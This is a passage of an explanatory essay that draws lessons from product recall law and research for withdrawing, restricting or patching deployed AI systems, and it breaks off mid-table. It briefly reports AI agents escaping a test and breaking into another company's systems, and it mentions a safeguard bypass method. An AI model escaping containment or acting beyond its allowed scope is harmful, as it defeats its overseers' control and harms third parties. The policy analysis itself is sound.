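# What product recall research implies for withdrawing or patching deployed AI systems

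## What a recall is and how it carries over to AI

A product recall is an organised effort to deal with a safety defect in goods that people already own or use. The company may repair or replace the product, refund its price, disable it or take it back. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator of vehicle safety, reports that there were 982 vehicle safety recalls in the United States in 2025, affecting more than 30 million vehicles (*Vehicle Recalls General FAQ Handout*, 2026). Other agencies oversee recalls of food, medicines, medical devices and household goods.

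AI suppliers face a similar problem when a system already in use turns out to behave harmfully. For example, a chatbot might occasionally recommend a dangerous dose of a common medicine. The supplier can change the system, remove some of its functions, switch it off or, if the software runs in a device, recall the device. Someone then has to check whether the harm has stopped. Car recalls are the natural place to begin because US carmakers have worked under recall rules since the 1960s, and those rules produce a public record.

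### One recall from start to finish

In April 2023 Chrysler recalled 165,503 Ram ProMaster vans from model years 2019 to 2021. Debris inside the transmission could stop the park pawl, the catch that locks the transmission in "park", from engaging fully. A parked van might then roll away, according to the summary in Recalldex's *Unsecured Transmission May Cause Rollaway*.

US law treats a vehicle fault as a safety defect if it poses an unreasonable risk and may exist in a group of vehicles of the same design or manufacture. *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, NHTSA's booklet for owners, lists a broken air conditioner as a fault that does not qualify. Manufacturers start most recalls before NHTSA gets involved. Others begin when NHTSA staff see a pattern in owners' complaints and open an investigation.

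NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) describes what a maker must do once it has concluded that a defect exists. The maker files a report with NHTSA that identifies the vehicles, summarises the problem and describes a plan for a free remedy. It then has 60 days to write to the owners. If the remedy is not ready, it must send an interim letter and a second one later. According to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Recalls Report* (2026), nearly 80% of the recalls from 2021 to 2025 had a final remedy within 60 days, but those recalls covered only 53% of the vehicles, so larger recalls tended to wait longer for a remedy. Chrysler met the 60-day limit for its letters. Recall Checker's *Unsecured Transmission May Cause Rollaway* (2023) dates the recall to 27 April, and the first letters went out eight weeks later, on 22 June.

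Owners kept their vans and paid nothing for the remedy. Dealers updated the software that controls the engine and transmission, inspected the transmission, and replaced all or part of it if necessary. Chrysler's instructions, which NHTSA publishes, required dealers to send back the old transmission if they fitted a new one, or to make the old part unusable if they replaced only a smaller assembly.

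After that comes the counting. A maker must report its progress for eight quarters and then once a year for three years. Dealers had remedied 3,321 vans by the end of June 2023, about a week after the first letters, and 35,093 by the end of September, as NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V-301* (2023) shows. A year later the total stood at 92,681 in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V-301* (2024), and at the end of 2025 it had reached 110,352 in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V301* (2026). NHTSA turns such counts into a completion rate. It divides the number of vehicles remedied by the number recalled, after subtracting those that owners have scrapped, exported or lost to theft. Chrysler had removed 3,926 vans from the count, so the rate is

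110,352 ÷ (165,503 − 3,926) = 68.3%.

Two and a half years after the first letters, nearly a third of the vans had still not had the free repair. The manufacturer reported that figure, and NHTSA has too little data to verify the counts it receives. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* states that recalls do not "end" or "expire", and some owners get repairs late. Another Chrysler recall, from the spring of 2023, covered 35,829 vehicles with a frame stud that could puncture the fuel tank. The number repaired rose from 27,325 to 28,909 in the year after the eighth quarter, according to NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 23V191* (2026).

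### What the law calls a recall

A recalled vehicle seldom goes back to its maker. The maker may repair it, replace it or give a refund, and only in rare cases repurchases it, as NHTSA's *Vehicle Recalls* explains. A safety defect needs a recall whether it is mechanical, electrical or "governed by software", in the words of NHTSA's *Consumer Alert*. The remedy can also be software. NHTSA recognises over-the-air updates, which a maker sends to the vehicle over a network without a workshop visit, and treats their use as one of the signs of a high-risk recall.

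The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees toys, appliances and other household goods, uses the word "recall" even more broadly. Its staff call every corrective action a recall, whether the firm offers a refund, a replacement, a repair or only a public warning. They do so because the public and the media respond more readily to that word, according to CPSC's *How to Conduct a Recall*. For recalls that the CPSC orders, the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) covers any one or more of the actions in the order, and the first possible action listed in the U.S. Code is to stop distributing the product.

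The online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) defines a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recall as a firm's "removal or correction" of a marketed product that breaks the law badly enough for the FDA to take legal action. If the violation is minor or there is none, the FDA calls the removal or correction a "market withdrawal". A "correction" leaves the product where it is. It includes repair, adjustment, relabelling and monitoring patients, for example when a surgeon would rather leave an implant in place. The FDA sorts recalls into three classes, from class I, where there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, to class III, where harm is unlikely. NHTSA does not grade its recalls this way.

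Under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, "withdrawal" means any measure to keep a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines recall as any measure aimed at "return to the provider or taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have. A deployer is an organisation or professional that uses the AI system in its own work. The Act excludes personal, non-professional use from that term, so the definition of recall, read literally, leaves out a chatbot that only private individuals use.

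A company can therefore carry out an AI Act recall remotely, by switching the system off. The European Commission's *Article 20* requires the provider of a high-risk system that breaks the rules to bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, and lists these as separate options. The most common remedy for a car, a repair that leaves it with its owner, counts as a recall under American vehicle law, but the closest equivalent for AI is listed separately from recall in Europe.

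From here on, "recall" is used in the broad sense of an organised effort to repair, replace, refund, disable or take back a product already in use because of a safety defect. "Withdrawal" means only that further supply stops, whatever happens to the copies already in use. The "remedy" is whatever the supplier does about the defect. For an AI system, it may be a patch that changes the system's behaviour while it stays in use, a restriction on its functions or users, a shutdown, or the physical return of a device.

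### What there is to repair in an AI system

A chatbot runs on a language model, which consists largely of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. To answer a question, a computer converts the text into numbers and combines them with the weights to calculate a probability for every fragment of text that could come next. It picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The weights are set by training rather than by hand. A program adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs resemble the training examples or score well with the person or program grading them. The developer of the chatbot with the dangerous doses therefore can't fix it by deleting a faulty line from the weights file, which contains only numbers.

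The developer can train the model further, for instance on correct answers about medicines. This changes the weights, and since every answer depends on them, it can shift answers on other subjects as well. Alternatively, the developer can leave the weights alone and change what surrounds them. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, written in ordinary language, that the supplier places ahead of each user's text. It might tell the model to send all questions about doses to a pharmacist. A filter is a separate program that checks what goes in or comes out and blocks what it recognises as dangerous. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop of security and AI specialists, uses "AI model" for the trained weights alone and "AI system" for the whole, including the software, rules and hardware around them. In these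 terms, a new filter improves the system but leaves the model's tendency to produce dangerous answers unchanged.

How much of this a supplier can do alone depends on who holds the copy. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and people reach it through a website or an app, so one change by the provider reaches all of them. Many companies instead build products on a fixed version. Their software sends requests to the provider through a programming interface, which lets one program use another, and each request specifies a version whose weights stay the same. If the provider publishes a corrected version, the deployer's product keeps using the old one until the deployer switches or the provider turns the old one off.

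AI also comes as software inside a device, such as a car or a patient monitor, where the developer has to send a correction over a network or wait for a workshop to install it. Some developers publish a model's weights for download. Anyone can then copy the file, run it on a private machine and train it further, and the developer cannot change or count those copies.

### How a behavioural defect differs from a cracked part

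A behavioural defect is a tendency of an AI system to act harmfully in some situations, usually only some of the time. Chance also plays a part in physical defects, but often only in determining which units have them. Some recalled ProMaster vans may have had no debris in their transmissions, and a dealer could find out by inspecting each one. (NHTSA counts a vehicle that passes inspection as remedied.) With an AI system, chance plays a part in every use. If the chatbot gives a dangerous dose once in 10,000 questions about medicines, a tester who asks 1,000 such questions has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, while a service that answers a million a day will produce about 100 dangerous answers daily.

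That rate is an average over very different situations. A model may answer a question safely in English but dangerously in another language, or fail only late in a long conversation or only under one deployer's system prompt. Nobody can try every possible input. Musser and colleagues list this among the differences between flaws in AI and flaws in ordinary software, and add that people often disagree about what counts as a flaw. Their example is a person who wears sunglasses to defeat a face-recognition system, which one observer might call an attack and another normal behaviour.

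Every copy of a given version of an AI model has the same weights, so every copy shares the defect. In a manufactured product, debris or a crack may affect only part of a production run, though a design fault can affect all of it. Investigators can study any copy of the model, but no user has a sound one. Copies that deployers have trained further are a partial exception because they come to differ from one another, and Musser and colleagues warn that a measure that works on one version may not work on another.

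A flaw in an AI model may also have no single cause. Debris and a pawl caused the rollaway risk in the vans, but Musser and colleagues write that a model's flaw generally comes from a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm. To remove it, the developer may have to retrain the model, which could be very expensive and worsen its performance on harmless requests, or removal may not be feasible at all. They expected developers to leave systems with known flaws online more often and only reduce the risk. Their workshop met in July 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and dealt with deliberate attacks, so its conclusions apply to accidental harm only by analogy. The analogy is fair, though, because harmful behavior that no attacker provokes also comes from training.

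### Coverage and efficacy

A remedy can fail to reach some copies, and it can fail to work on the copies it reaches. Coverage is the share of affected copies to which the remedy has been applied, as measured by the completion rate in a car recall. Efficacy is the share of the harmful behaviour that the remedy removes from those copies. If every copy causes the same amount of harm, the remedy removes a share of the total harm equal to coverage multiplied by efficacy.

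In two invented cases, a carmaker's cars and an AI company's system each cause 1,000 harmful incidents a year. The carmaker repairs 70% of its cars, and the repair prevents 95% of the incidents in those cars. The recall therefore prevents 665 incidents a year (1,000 × 0.70 × 0.95) and leaves 335, of which 300 happen in unrepaired cars. The AI company patches every copy, but the patch prevents only 60% of incidents. The remaining 400 all happen in copies recorded as patched, so the AI company is left with more incidents than the carmaker despite its 100% completion rate.

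The two companies also need different improvements. By reaching every owner, the carmaker would prevent another 285 incidents, against 35 from perfecting the repair. The AI company has no coverage left to gain. (Real harm is less even than this. If the unrepaired cars are also the ones on the road most, more than 300 incidents remain in them.)

Car recalls can have efficacy problems too. In 2023 Chrysler recalled 305,282 vehicles over incorrectly installed rear coil springs, and after eight quarters it had reported 293,113 as remedied, according to NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 23V413* (2026). That is a completion rate of 96.6%. In December 2025 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier recall was adequate. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025) gives the query's subject as "Post Remedy Failures" and lists 20 reports. Twenty reports among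 nearly 300,000 vehicles do not prove that the repair was bad, but a completion rate cannot show whether a repair works because it only counts the vehicles repaired.

In the invented figures, coverage is what limits a recall of cars, and efficacy is what limits a recall of AI. We need evidence to tell whether this is true of real recalls, and the answer may differ between a hosted model and weights that thousands of strangers have downloaded.

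## Deciding to act, and why firms delay

The company that made a faulty product is usually the one that decides to remedy it. Manufacturers started more than 84% of American car recalls up to 1982, according to *The Rationale for Regulation* (Marcus and Bromiley, 1988), though the recalls that NHTSA initiated were larger, at about 90,000 vehicles on average against 18,000 for the manufacturers' own. The company generally makes this decision while people are still using the product, and it knows that a recall will cost it money. Researchers have argued for forty years about whether companies in this position have enough reason to act quickly.

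### What investors do to a firm that recalls

In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) looked at the share prices of American carmakers around major recalls from 1967 to 1981 and found that the companies lost far more in market value than the recalls directly cost. Marcus and Bromiley, citing the paper, put the loss at nearly seven times the direct cost, though economists who cite it do not all give the same multiple. If that is right, a manager who cares about shareholders has a strong reason not to sell defective cars.

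The fall in a company's share price when it announces a recall understates the full loss, because investors already expect some recalls. Suppose a company is worth R without a recall and R − C with one, and investors put the probability of a recall at p. Before any news, its shares are worth R − pC. When it announces a recall, they fall to R − C, a drop of (1 − p)C rather than the full C. Jarrell and Peltzman set p at 0.10, because each company had two or three major recalls a year, or about one in every ten two-week periods. The drop would then be 90% of the full loss, and correcting for this hardly changed their results.

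Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) disputed the finding in a re-examination published in the same journal and also called *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*. Marcus and Bromiley partly reproduced it. They found similar losses in the two days around a recall, but the loss had almost disappeared when they followed the shares for ten days.

In a closer follow-up study, *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, Bromiley and Marcus (1989) identified 147 major recalls in four two-year periods and excluded those the *Wall Street Journal* had hinted at during the previous year. For the remaining 91, they compared the company's share returns around the announcement with its average over 229 earlier trading days. Prices rebounded after about a week. The losses came largely from 1977–78, when NHTSA enforced the law vigorously, and from Chrysler, which faced a heightened risk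 of bankruptcy in the 1970s. Returns showed no consistent pattern from one recall to the next, and managers mostly deal with recalls one at a time. Ford's share price fell on the day a court acquitted the company in a case about the Pinto's fuel tank and rose after Ford announced a quarterly loss. A Ford financial officer concluded that the market was an unreliable guide.

Even a large and lasting loss might not deter a company from selling a defective product. Bromiley and Marcus borrow a model from the economist Gary Becker, in which a company multiplies the loss it would suffer if regulators caught it by the probability of being caught, then compares the result with the income from selling the product. In a hypothetical case, a forced recall that would cost $200 million and has a one-in-ten chance of happening is an expected loss of $20 million. If fixing the defect now would cost $50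 million, the company does better financially to keep quiet. Bromiley and Marcus applied the model to a forced recall of 1.5 million vehicles and concluded that the market deters defects only when enforcement is vigorous and a recall very likely. The data are old and cover four American carmakers, but the reasoning does not depend on cars. A privately held AI developer has even less to deter it, because it has no daily share price that could fall.

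### Why the worst defects can wait longest

A penalty for recalling a product discourages recalls, but companies would have a reason to hurry if the penalty grew with delay. *Moore School research finds more severe product issues typically delay recalls* (Vath, 2017) reports that Eilert, Jayachandran and their co-authors found such a penalty among carmakers, whose share prices fell further the longer they had taken to recall. Yet the carmakers took longer to recall for severe defects than for minor ones, which the researchers had not expected. Jayachandran suggests that nobody wants to own up to a serious problem, so the news travels slowly inside the company, and that serious problems also take more investigation.

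Mukherjee, Ball, Darby and Ketchen found a similar pattern in 2,144 medical device recalls by 50 listed companies between 2002 and 2015. An extra three weeks of delay nearly doubled the fall in share price on average, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Paper: CEO stock ownership affects medical device recall timing*. The effect was strongest for severe defects and not significant for minor ones. They also linked a 2% increase in the chief executive's shareholding to a delay of 26 days.

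This is odd, since a chief executive with more shares has more to lose from a late recall. Mukherjee hopes his results will persuade executives that "the waiting game doesn't ultimately work", but his data can't quite establish that because they include only defects that ended in a recall. They leave out companies that waited, heard no more about the problem and never recalled anything. Late recalls may therefore be expensive while waiting still pays on average, which is the comparison in Becker's model.

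*Automotive Recall Decision Making*, a Drexel University doctoral thesis, links a longer time to recall with a lower repair rate. Users of cars that are recalled late therefore wait longer for a repair and are also less likely to get one.

Companies also seem to watch one another. Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues tested this in *Hiding in the Herd* (2022) on 3,117 car recalls from 1966 to 2013. They used a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event raises the chance of another soon afterwards, and estimated that 73% of the recalls fell into clusters. A typical cluster began after 16 days without a recall and lasted 34 days, with 7.6 recalls after the first. The first company's fall in share price was up to 67% larger than the falls at companies that followed, so each company has a reason to let a competitor go first.

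Clusters could also form innocently, for instance when several carmakers buy the same faulty part. The timing has probably changed too. The sample averages about 65 recalls a year, while NHTSA counted 982 in 2025, and at that rate a gap of 16 days is hard to imagine. The FDA requires firms to report the date they became aware of a defect, but NHTSA does not (Roddel, 2021, *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties*). Co-author Kaitlin Wowak proposes that carmakers report that date too, a modest change that makes sense whether or not the clustering is deliberate. AI developers also follow each other's announcements closely, but whether they time bad news in this way is an open question.

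### Waiting to know the cause

Money explains only part of the delay. Ball, Shah and Donohue (2018), in *The decision to recall*, ran an experiment with 167 managers at a large medical device company and repeated it with 614 people recruited online. They varied the facts of a hypothetical defect and asked whether the participant would recall the product. Participants were more likely to recall it when they understood the root cause, and less likely when a physician could detect the defect before using the device.

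The managers' trust in physicians to catch the faulty devices explains the second result. A further experiment with 372 people recruited online supported this explanation. When the defect was detectable, participants thought patients were in less danger, and this influenced them more than the cost of a recall did. As for the first result, Shah says in Medical Xpress' *Medical device managers rely on physicians to screen out defects* (2018) that most of the managers are technically minded people who want to know "why" before taking a costly step. The FDA does not require them to wait for the answer. Managers who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking recalled less often, perhaps because they looked for more information first.

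Firms have good reason to be cautious about recalls. Toyota recalled almost ten million vehicles between 2008 and 2010 over alleged unintended acceleration. Ball and colleagues cite it as a company that may have recalled products unnecessarily. The clustering researchers associate the affair with 37 deaths and cite Toyota as a company that hesitated while its customers were at risk. Specialists still disagree about the case years later, so a manager with a few weeks of complaints will not find the decision easy.

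Waiting to find the cause before acting is a worse policy for AI than for devices. An engineer can often trace a device failure to a part or a production step, but a behavioural defect may have no single cause, as Musser and colleagues warned. A developer that insists on finding one could wait indefinitely. A supplier that tells users to check important answers is also relying on them to catch errors, much as the managers relied on physicians. Users are less able to do this because they lack physicians' training, and someone who asks a chatbot about a dose usually doesn't know the right one.

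### Sell first, fix later

Firms ought to delay less when a repair is cheap. Sending a software patch to a million customers costs little more than sending it to one, so a software company has less to lose by acting at once. In April 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version of its GPT-4o model within days of a faulty update, faster than any carmaker could have replaced a mechanical part.

Cheap patches can also make a company less careful before release. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a software firm that chooses how long to test its product and how much to spend on patches afterwards. In the model, writing a patch costs about the same however many customers the firm has, but the gain from releasing early grows with the number of customers. A firm in a larger market therefore has more reason to release a product with more bugs and repair it later.

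An example with invented numbers shows why cars differ from software. Suppose releasing software a month early earns $10 per customer but leaves bugs that cost $2 million to patch, however many customers there are. With 100,000 customers, the firm earns only $1 million from the early release, so it does better to keep testing. With a million customers, it earns $10 million and does better to release. A carmaker that earns the same $10 but must pay $15 to repair each car loses $5 per car by releasing early, however many it sells. Neither calculation includes the harm customers suffer before the fix, unless they can make the company pay for it.

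A hosted AI model fits the cost side of this argument closely, since one change by the provider reaches every user. But the argument also depends on patches working, and a patch for a behavioural defect may remove only part of the harm. Testing differs too, because a developer would need a huge number of realistic conversations to find, before release, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, and those are easiest to get from real users. Developers would therefore have some reason to release early even if patches were expensive.

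The model in *Before It's Too Late*, tested on car industry data, predicts that a firm will consider delaying a recall when its profit margin is high relative to the cost of the recall. It also predicts delay when the firm notices the defect early and when media exposure would hurt sales more. A firm considering delay puts less effort into investigating, and less still if the defect seems likely to lead to a recall. A low repair cost raises the ratio of margin to cost, so by this logic cheap repairs could encourage delay. A quick repair and a delayed announcement are easier to combine for AI than for cars, because a provider can patch a hosted model quietly, within hours, and put off the announcement that would drive customers away. The system's behaviour may then change quickly while deployers and users who relied on its earlier answers hear nothing.

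Companies may also learn from expensive recalls. Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, followed 27 carmakers from 1995 to 2011 and found that larger recalls led to fewer injuries and fewer recalls later, partly through changes in reliability. If managers responded because of the expense, companies may learn little from inexpensive patches. That is a guess, and so is the wider claim that AI developers test less because they can patch. Researchers could check the wider claim by comparing developers of hosted models with those that publish their weights and cannot take them back. If the claim is right, developers that publish their weights should test more thoroughly before release, other things being equal.

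### What companies have done after AI harm

Records of what happens after AI incidents suggest that postponed fixes often do not happen, at least in public. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied 1,060 incidents submitted before December 2024 to AIAAIC, a volunteer-run public repository of AI failures and controversies. They developed categories by hand using 200 incidents, then used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to classify the full set.

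| What followed | Incidents | Share of 1,060 |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51.04% |
| Investigation | 357 | 33.68% |
| Content removed or product recalled | 121 | 11.42% |
| Change to the AI system's design or development | 112 | 10.57% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6.13% |
| Product or feature discontinued | 47 | 4.43% |

Because an incident can appear in several rows, removals, design changes and discontinuations together account for at most 280 incidents, or 26%. Some of these actions resemble a car company's response to a defect. Tesla recalled about 50,000 vehicles and dropped an "Assertive" driving mode. Microsoft tried several times to correct Tay, a chatbot that kept producing offensive posts, before shutting it down for good. Other actions are smaller. LinkedIn, for example, revised an algorithm for predicting names because it was biased by gender.

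The 10.57% figure for design changes has limitations. Most of the repository's information comes from news stories, so the researchers missed changes that companies didn't announce, and a hosted model is particularly easy to change without an announcement. Their language model also agreed with human coders on only 87% of the actions in a test sample. The 13% error rate is larger than the share being measured, so the figure is not precise to two decimal places. Many of the incidents also involve no defect in the usual sense. In one, a Massachusetts man used AI tools to make fake nude images of a woman he was stalking. A supplier could make this misuse harder but could not repair it the way a carmaker repairs a latch.

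Perez (2026) addresses a narrower question in a more recent count, *The Law of Stop*. Two language models from different laboratories independently classified some 1,400 incidents under rules fixed beforehand. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents Perez kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, the missing element was mostly the legal authority to order one for informational, economic and societal harm, and mostly the technical means for physical harm and for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). Neither count measures how long companies delayed, because nobody collects the dates on which AI developers learned of a defect.

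The decision is much easier before release. Once a system is in use, its supplier must choose between leaving people with a faulty service and taking away one they have come to rely on. OpenAI did not face that choice when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, before releasing it. OpenAI gave up whatever it had spent on the model and might have earned from it, but no users depended on the model, no deployers had built products on it, and there were no copies to withdraw or patch.

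### Duties and powers in December 2026

The law can shorten delays by setting a reporting deadline, but its effect depends largely on what triggers the deadline. A US carmaker must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a defect is a safety defect, so it can still delay by taking a long time to make that determination. The CPSC's deadline for household goods is triggered earlier, when a firm obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its product may present a substantial hazard. The firm must then report within 24 hours, though if it is unsure it normally has ten working days to investigate. The CPSC's trigger suits AI better, since a developer may never reach a firm conclusion about the defect.

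US federal law sets no such deadline for chatbots. According to Perez, Congress has not created a general power to stop an AI system, and state AI laws instead require reports, assessments or disclosures. Representative Ted Lieu is among the backers of shutdown legislation in Congress, and a bill introduced there in July 2026 is called the AI Kill Switch Act. Perez dislikes the metaphor because, he argues, an off-switch is an engineering problem, whereas the law has to settle who may use it, on what evidence, and who is responsible for using it wrongly or too late. He surveyed forty legal and policy instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements to stop in seven. None of them fully specified when a stopped system may resume.

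The European Union has the most far-reaching law on paper. Article 20 of its AI Act requires providers to act on high-risk systems that break the rules, but it is not yet in force. The EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

Two other articles have applied since 2 August 2026 under the Act's general timetable. Article 79 lets a national authority order an operator to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system within 15 working days at most, if the authority finds that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and does not comply with the Act. This power is weaker for now because most duties for high-risk systems are still on hold, which leaves fewer rules to enforce. Article 93 lets the European Commission request that the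 provider of a general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots, reduce a serious risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

Liability works more slowly but may have a larger effect on the calculation in the sell-first model. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defects, without requiring the victim to prove negligence. A manufacturer that still controls the software can also be liable for a harmful update, or for failing to supply an update that safety required. Releasing early and patching later therefore becomes more expensive if people are harmed before the patch. However, courts are to consider any recall when they decide whether a product was defective,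 which may give a company's lawyers a reason to avoid describing its next recall as one.

### The argument over recall authority

*From bans to recalls* (2026), a brief from the think tank Brookings, argues for a recall power over companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. It lists three kinds of harm: missing guardrails, addictive design and, especially for children, damage to social skills. If only one company makes its bot safer, it will lose users to more engaging competitors, so the brief argues for a rule that binds all of them. Several US proposals would restrict such bots for children. Critics call these proposals bans, but Brookings argues that they are recalls, because a company could bring its bot back once it had shown that the bot was safe.

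Calling these proposals recalls may help them politically, but it obscures how they differ from car recalls. To order a car recall, NHTSA must determine that a particular group of vehicles has a defect. The Brookings plan would start from a whole category of product and require the company to prove its product safe, which is closer to how regulators license medicines. There may be good reasons to license companion bots, but the record of car recalls is not evidence for doing so.

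Brookings also argues that a mandatory recall power works simply because it exists, even if an agency rarely uses it. The share-price studies give some reason to doubt this. NHTSA had the power to order recalls in both 1977–78 and 1982–83, but Bromiley and Marcus found losses to shareholders mainly in the earlier period, when the agency was using its powers aggressively. An unused power may still prompt companies to recall voluntarily, which share prices would not show, but it probably has less effect if companies think nobody will use it.

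One objection is that recalls may not be worth their cost. McDonald (2009), in *Do Auto Recalls Benefit the Public?*, wrote in the Cato Institute's magazine that nobody, including NHTSA, knew whether the safety benefits of American car recalls justified the expense. Unnecessary trips to a dealer use fuel and risk a crash. The fall in injuries that Kalaignanam and colleagues found partly answers this objection, but it does not compare benefits with costs. Users of a hosted chatbot don't need to travel to a dealer. The main drawback is the loss of a service that may be helping other people, and a regulator would have to estimate that loss for each case.

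The more serious worry is that officials might misuse a recall power for political ends, such as punishing a company they dislike or controlling what an AI system tells people. An episode from June 2026 gives this worry some support. Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model on 9 June. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from that model and from Claude Mythos 5, a version with some safeguards lifted for selected organisations. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a method of getting round the safeguards but, according to Perez, disclosed no specific national-security finding, and it never published the order. Anthropic objected that the weakness was narrow and already known. Access returned in stages until 1 July, after the company had trained a filter against the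 method.

Supporters of recall authority can draw the opposite lesson from the same events. The government stopped two models without any recall law, so the lack of one did not protect anyone. A statute could require the agency to publish its evidence and hear the company first. American vehicle law already requires part of this. As Marcus and Bromiley describe, NHTSA must notify the manufacturer and let it and other interested parties respond before an ordered recall takes effect. Anthropic itself accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

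That addresses the complaint about procedure better than the one about politics. Marcus and Bromiley note that the law leaves "unreasonable risk" vague, which gives NHTSA wide discretion, and enforcement rose and fell with the administration in office. Those swings affected carmakers in general. An agency with authority over AI speech could do more damage by singling out one company, and a hearing before the same agency would not prevent that. An appeal to a court that can quickly lift the order would help. So would limiting the power to specified physical, financial or security harms, although that would exclude some of the harm to children's social development that Brookings is most concerned about.

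### When to act before the cause is known

A supplier can't wait for any of these debates to finish. The question it faces is whether the harm it may prevent by acting now is worth the disruption. Let p be the probability that the defect is real, h the harm it does each day if it is real, e the share of that harm that a temporary measure would prevent, and c the daily cost of the measure to users and the company. Acting makes sense when

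p × e × h > c.

This condition does not depend on knowing the cause. Finding the cause is still useful, because a better-targeted measure prevents more harm and causes less disruption, but that is a reason to improve the measure later.

Suppose the company thinks there is a 30% chance that the reports reflect a real defect, in which case the chatbot gives 100 dangerous answers a day about doses and two of the people who receive them are poisoned. Sending all questions about doses to a pharmacist would prevent 90% of the harm. On average, this would prevent 0.3 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.54 poisonings per day, or about one every two days, although the company will probably find that nothing was wrong. Most people would act, despite the inconvenience to everyone else who asks about a dose and some risk to those who can't reach a pharmacist.

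Few companies will have reliable numbers on the first day, so they need to agree on thresholds in advance. The thresholds proposed below require less evidence as the possible harm gets worse, which reverses the pattern that Eilert and her colleagues found among carmakers. The first two deadlines are based on the CPSC's periods for reporting and investigation.

| Plausible harm if the defect is real | Evidence that is enough | First step |
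|---|---|---|
| Death, serious injury or an attack on other people's computer systems | One credible case that the logs confirm, or one reproduction in testing | Restrict the function or roll back within 24 hours |
| Financial loss, exposure of private data or a treatable injury | Several independent reports of the same pattern, or a rate clearly above the previous version's | Restrict or roll back within ten working days |
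| Errors that users notice and can easily undo | A measured rate that persists | Patch in the next planned release |

A supplier should put a defect in the bottom row only if it has evidence that users notice the error. The managers in Ball's study assumed that physicians would, which is easy to assume without evidence.

A supplier also should not wait because its testers could not reproduce the problem. If the chatbot fails on one in 10,000 questions, testers need to ask about 30,000 relevant questions to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. A few hundred answers without a failure should therefore barely change p.

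Acting before the cause is known has a precedent in AI. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. Hugging Face was the victim and had every reason to hurry, but a supplier has to restrict its own product, so it helps to give the decision to a named person whose pay does not depend on sales or the share price. That person should record when the first credible report arrived and, on the day of the restriction, write down what test result would justify lifting it.

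## Restricting or shutting down the service

A supplier can rarely repair a behavioural defect in a day, or even in ten. In that time it can usually only keep people away from the harm while engineers work on a repair. Recall practice treats protecting people and repairing the defect as separate jobs.

### Stopping exposure before a repair exists

US law bars dealers from delivering a new car under recall until the defect is remedied. Carmakers often reinforce this with a stop-sale order, which tells dealers to hold the cars they have in stock. The order does not repair the cars or help people who already own one. The maker can issue those owners a "do not drive" warning or, if a parked car might catch fire, a warning to park it outside. The standard form for reporting recalls lists both warnings as consumer advisories, separate from the remedy, as in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report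 26E035* (2026), filed by the robotaxi company Waymo.

A company can stop exposure to a defect without knowing its cause, but a warning works only if owners obey it. In November 2022, Stellantis urged the owners of about 276,000 older Dodge and Chrysler cars to stop driving them until a dealer had replaced their Takata airbag inflators. Those cars had been under recall for years. The provider of a hosted AI model can switch off the faulty function without anyone's cooperation.

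NHTSA accepts such a restriction as an interim remedy but still requires the company to provide a final one. In spring 2026 Waymo recalled software that might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on a fast road. By 20 April the company had tightened the weather limits on its cars and updated their maps. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes this as a change to the cars' approved scope of operation. In its reply, NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the actual remedy. No US federal rule puts a similar duty on chatbot providers, so they can add a filter and leave the underlying defect unfixed.

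### Five kinds of correction

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists five kinds of action a developer can take when a model proves dangerous after release. The paper focuses on catastrophes, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen, but the list also works for everyday harm. It applies only to models whose provider still controls access. The paper gives no times for most of these actions, so the speeds in the table are rough estimates.

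| Correction | What it stops | How fast | Who loses what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on users: block some people, or admit only approved ones | Misuse by people the provider can identify | Minutes, once it has identified them | Blocked users lose the service, including any blocked by mistake |
| Limits on frequency: cap requests, users or applications | Some of the volume of harm | Minutes | Heavy users and automated products lose capacity |
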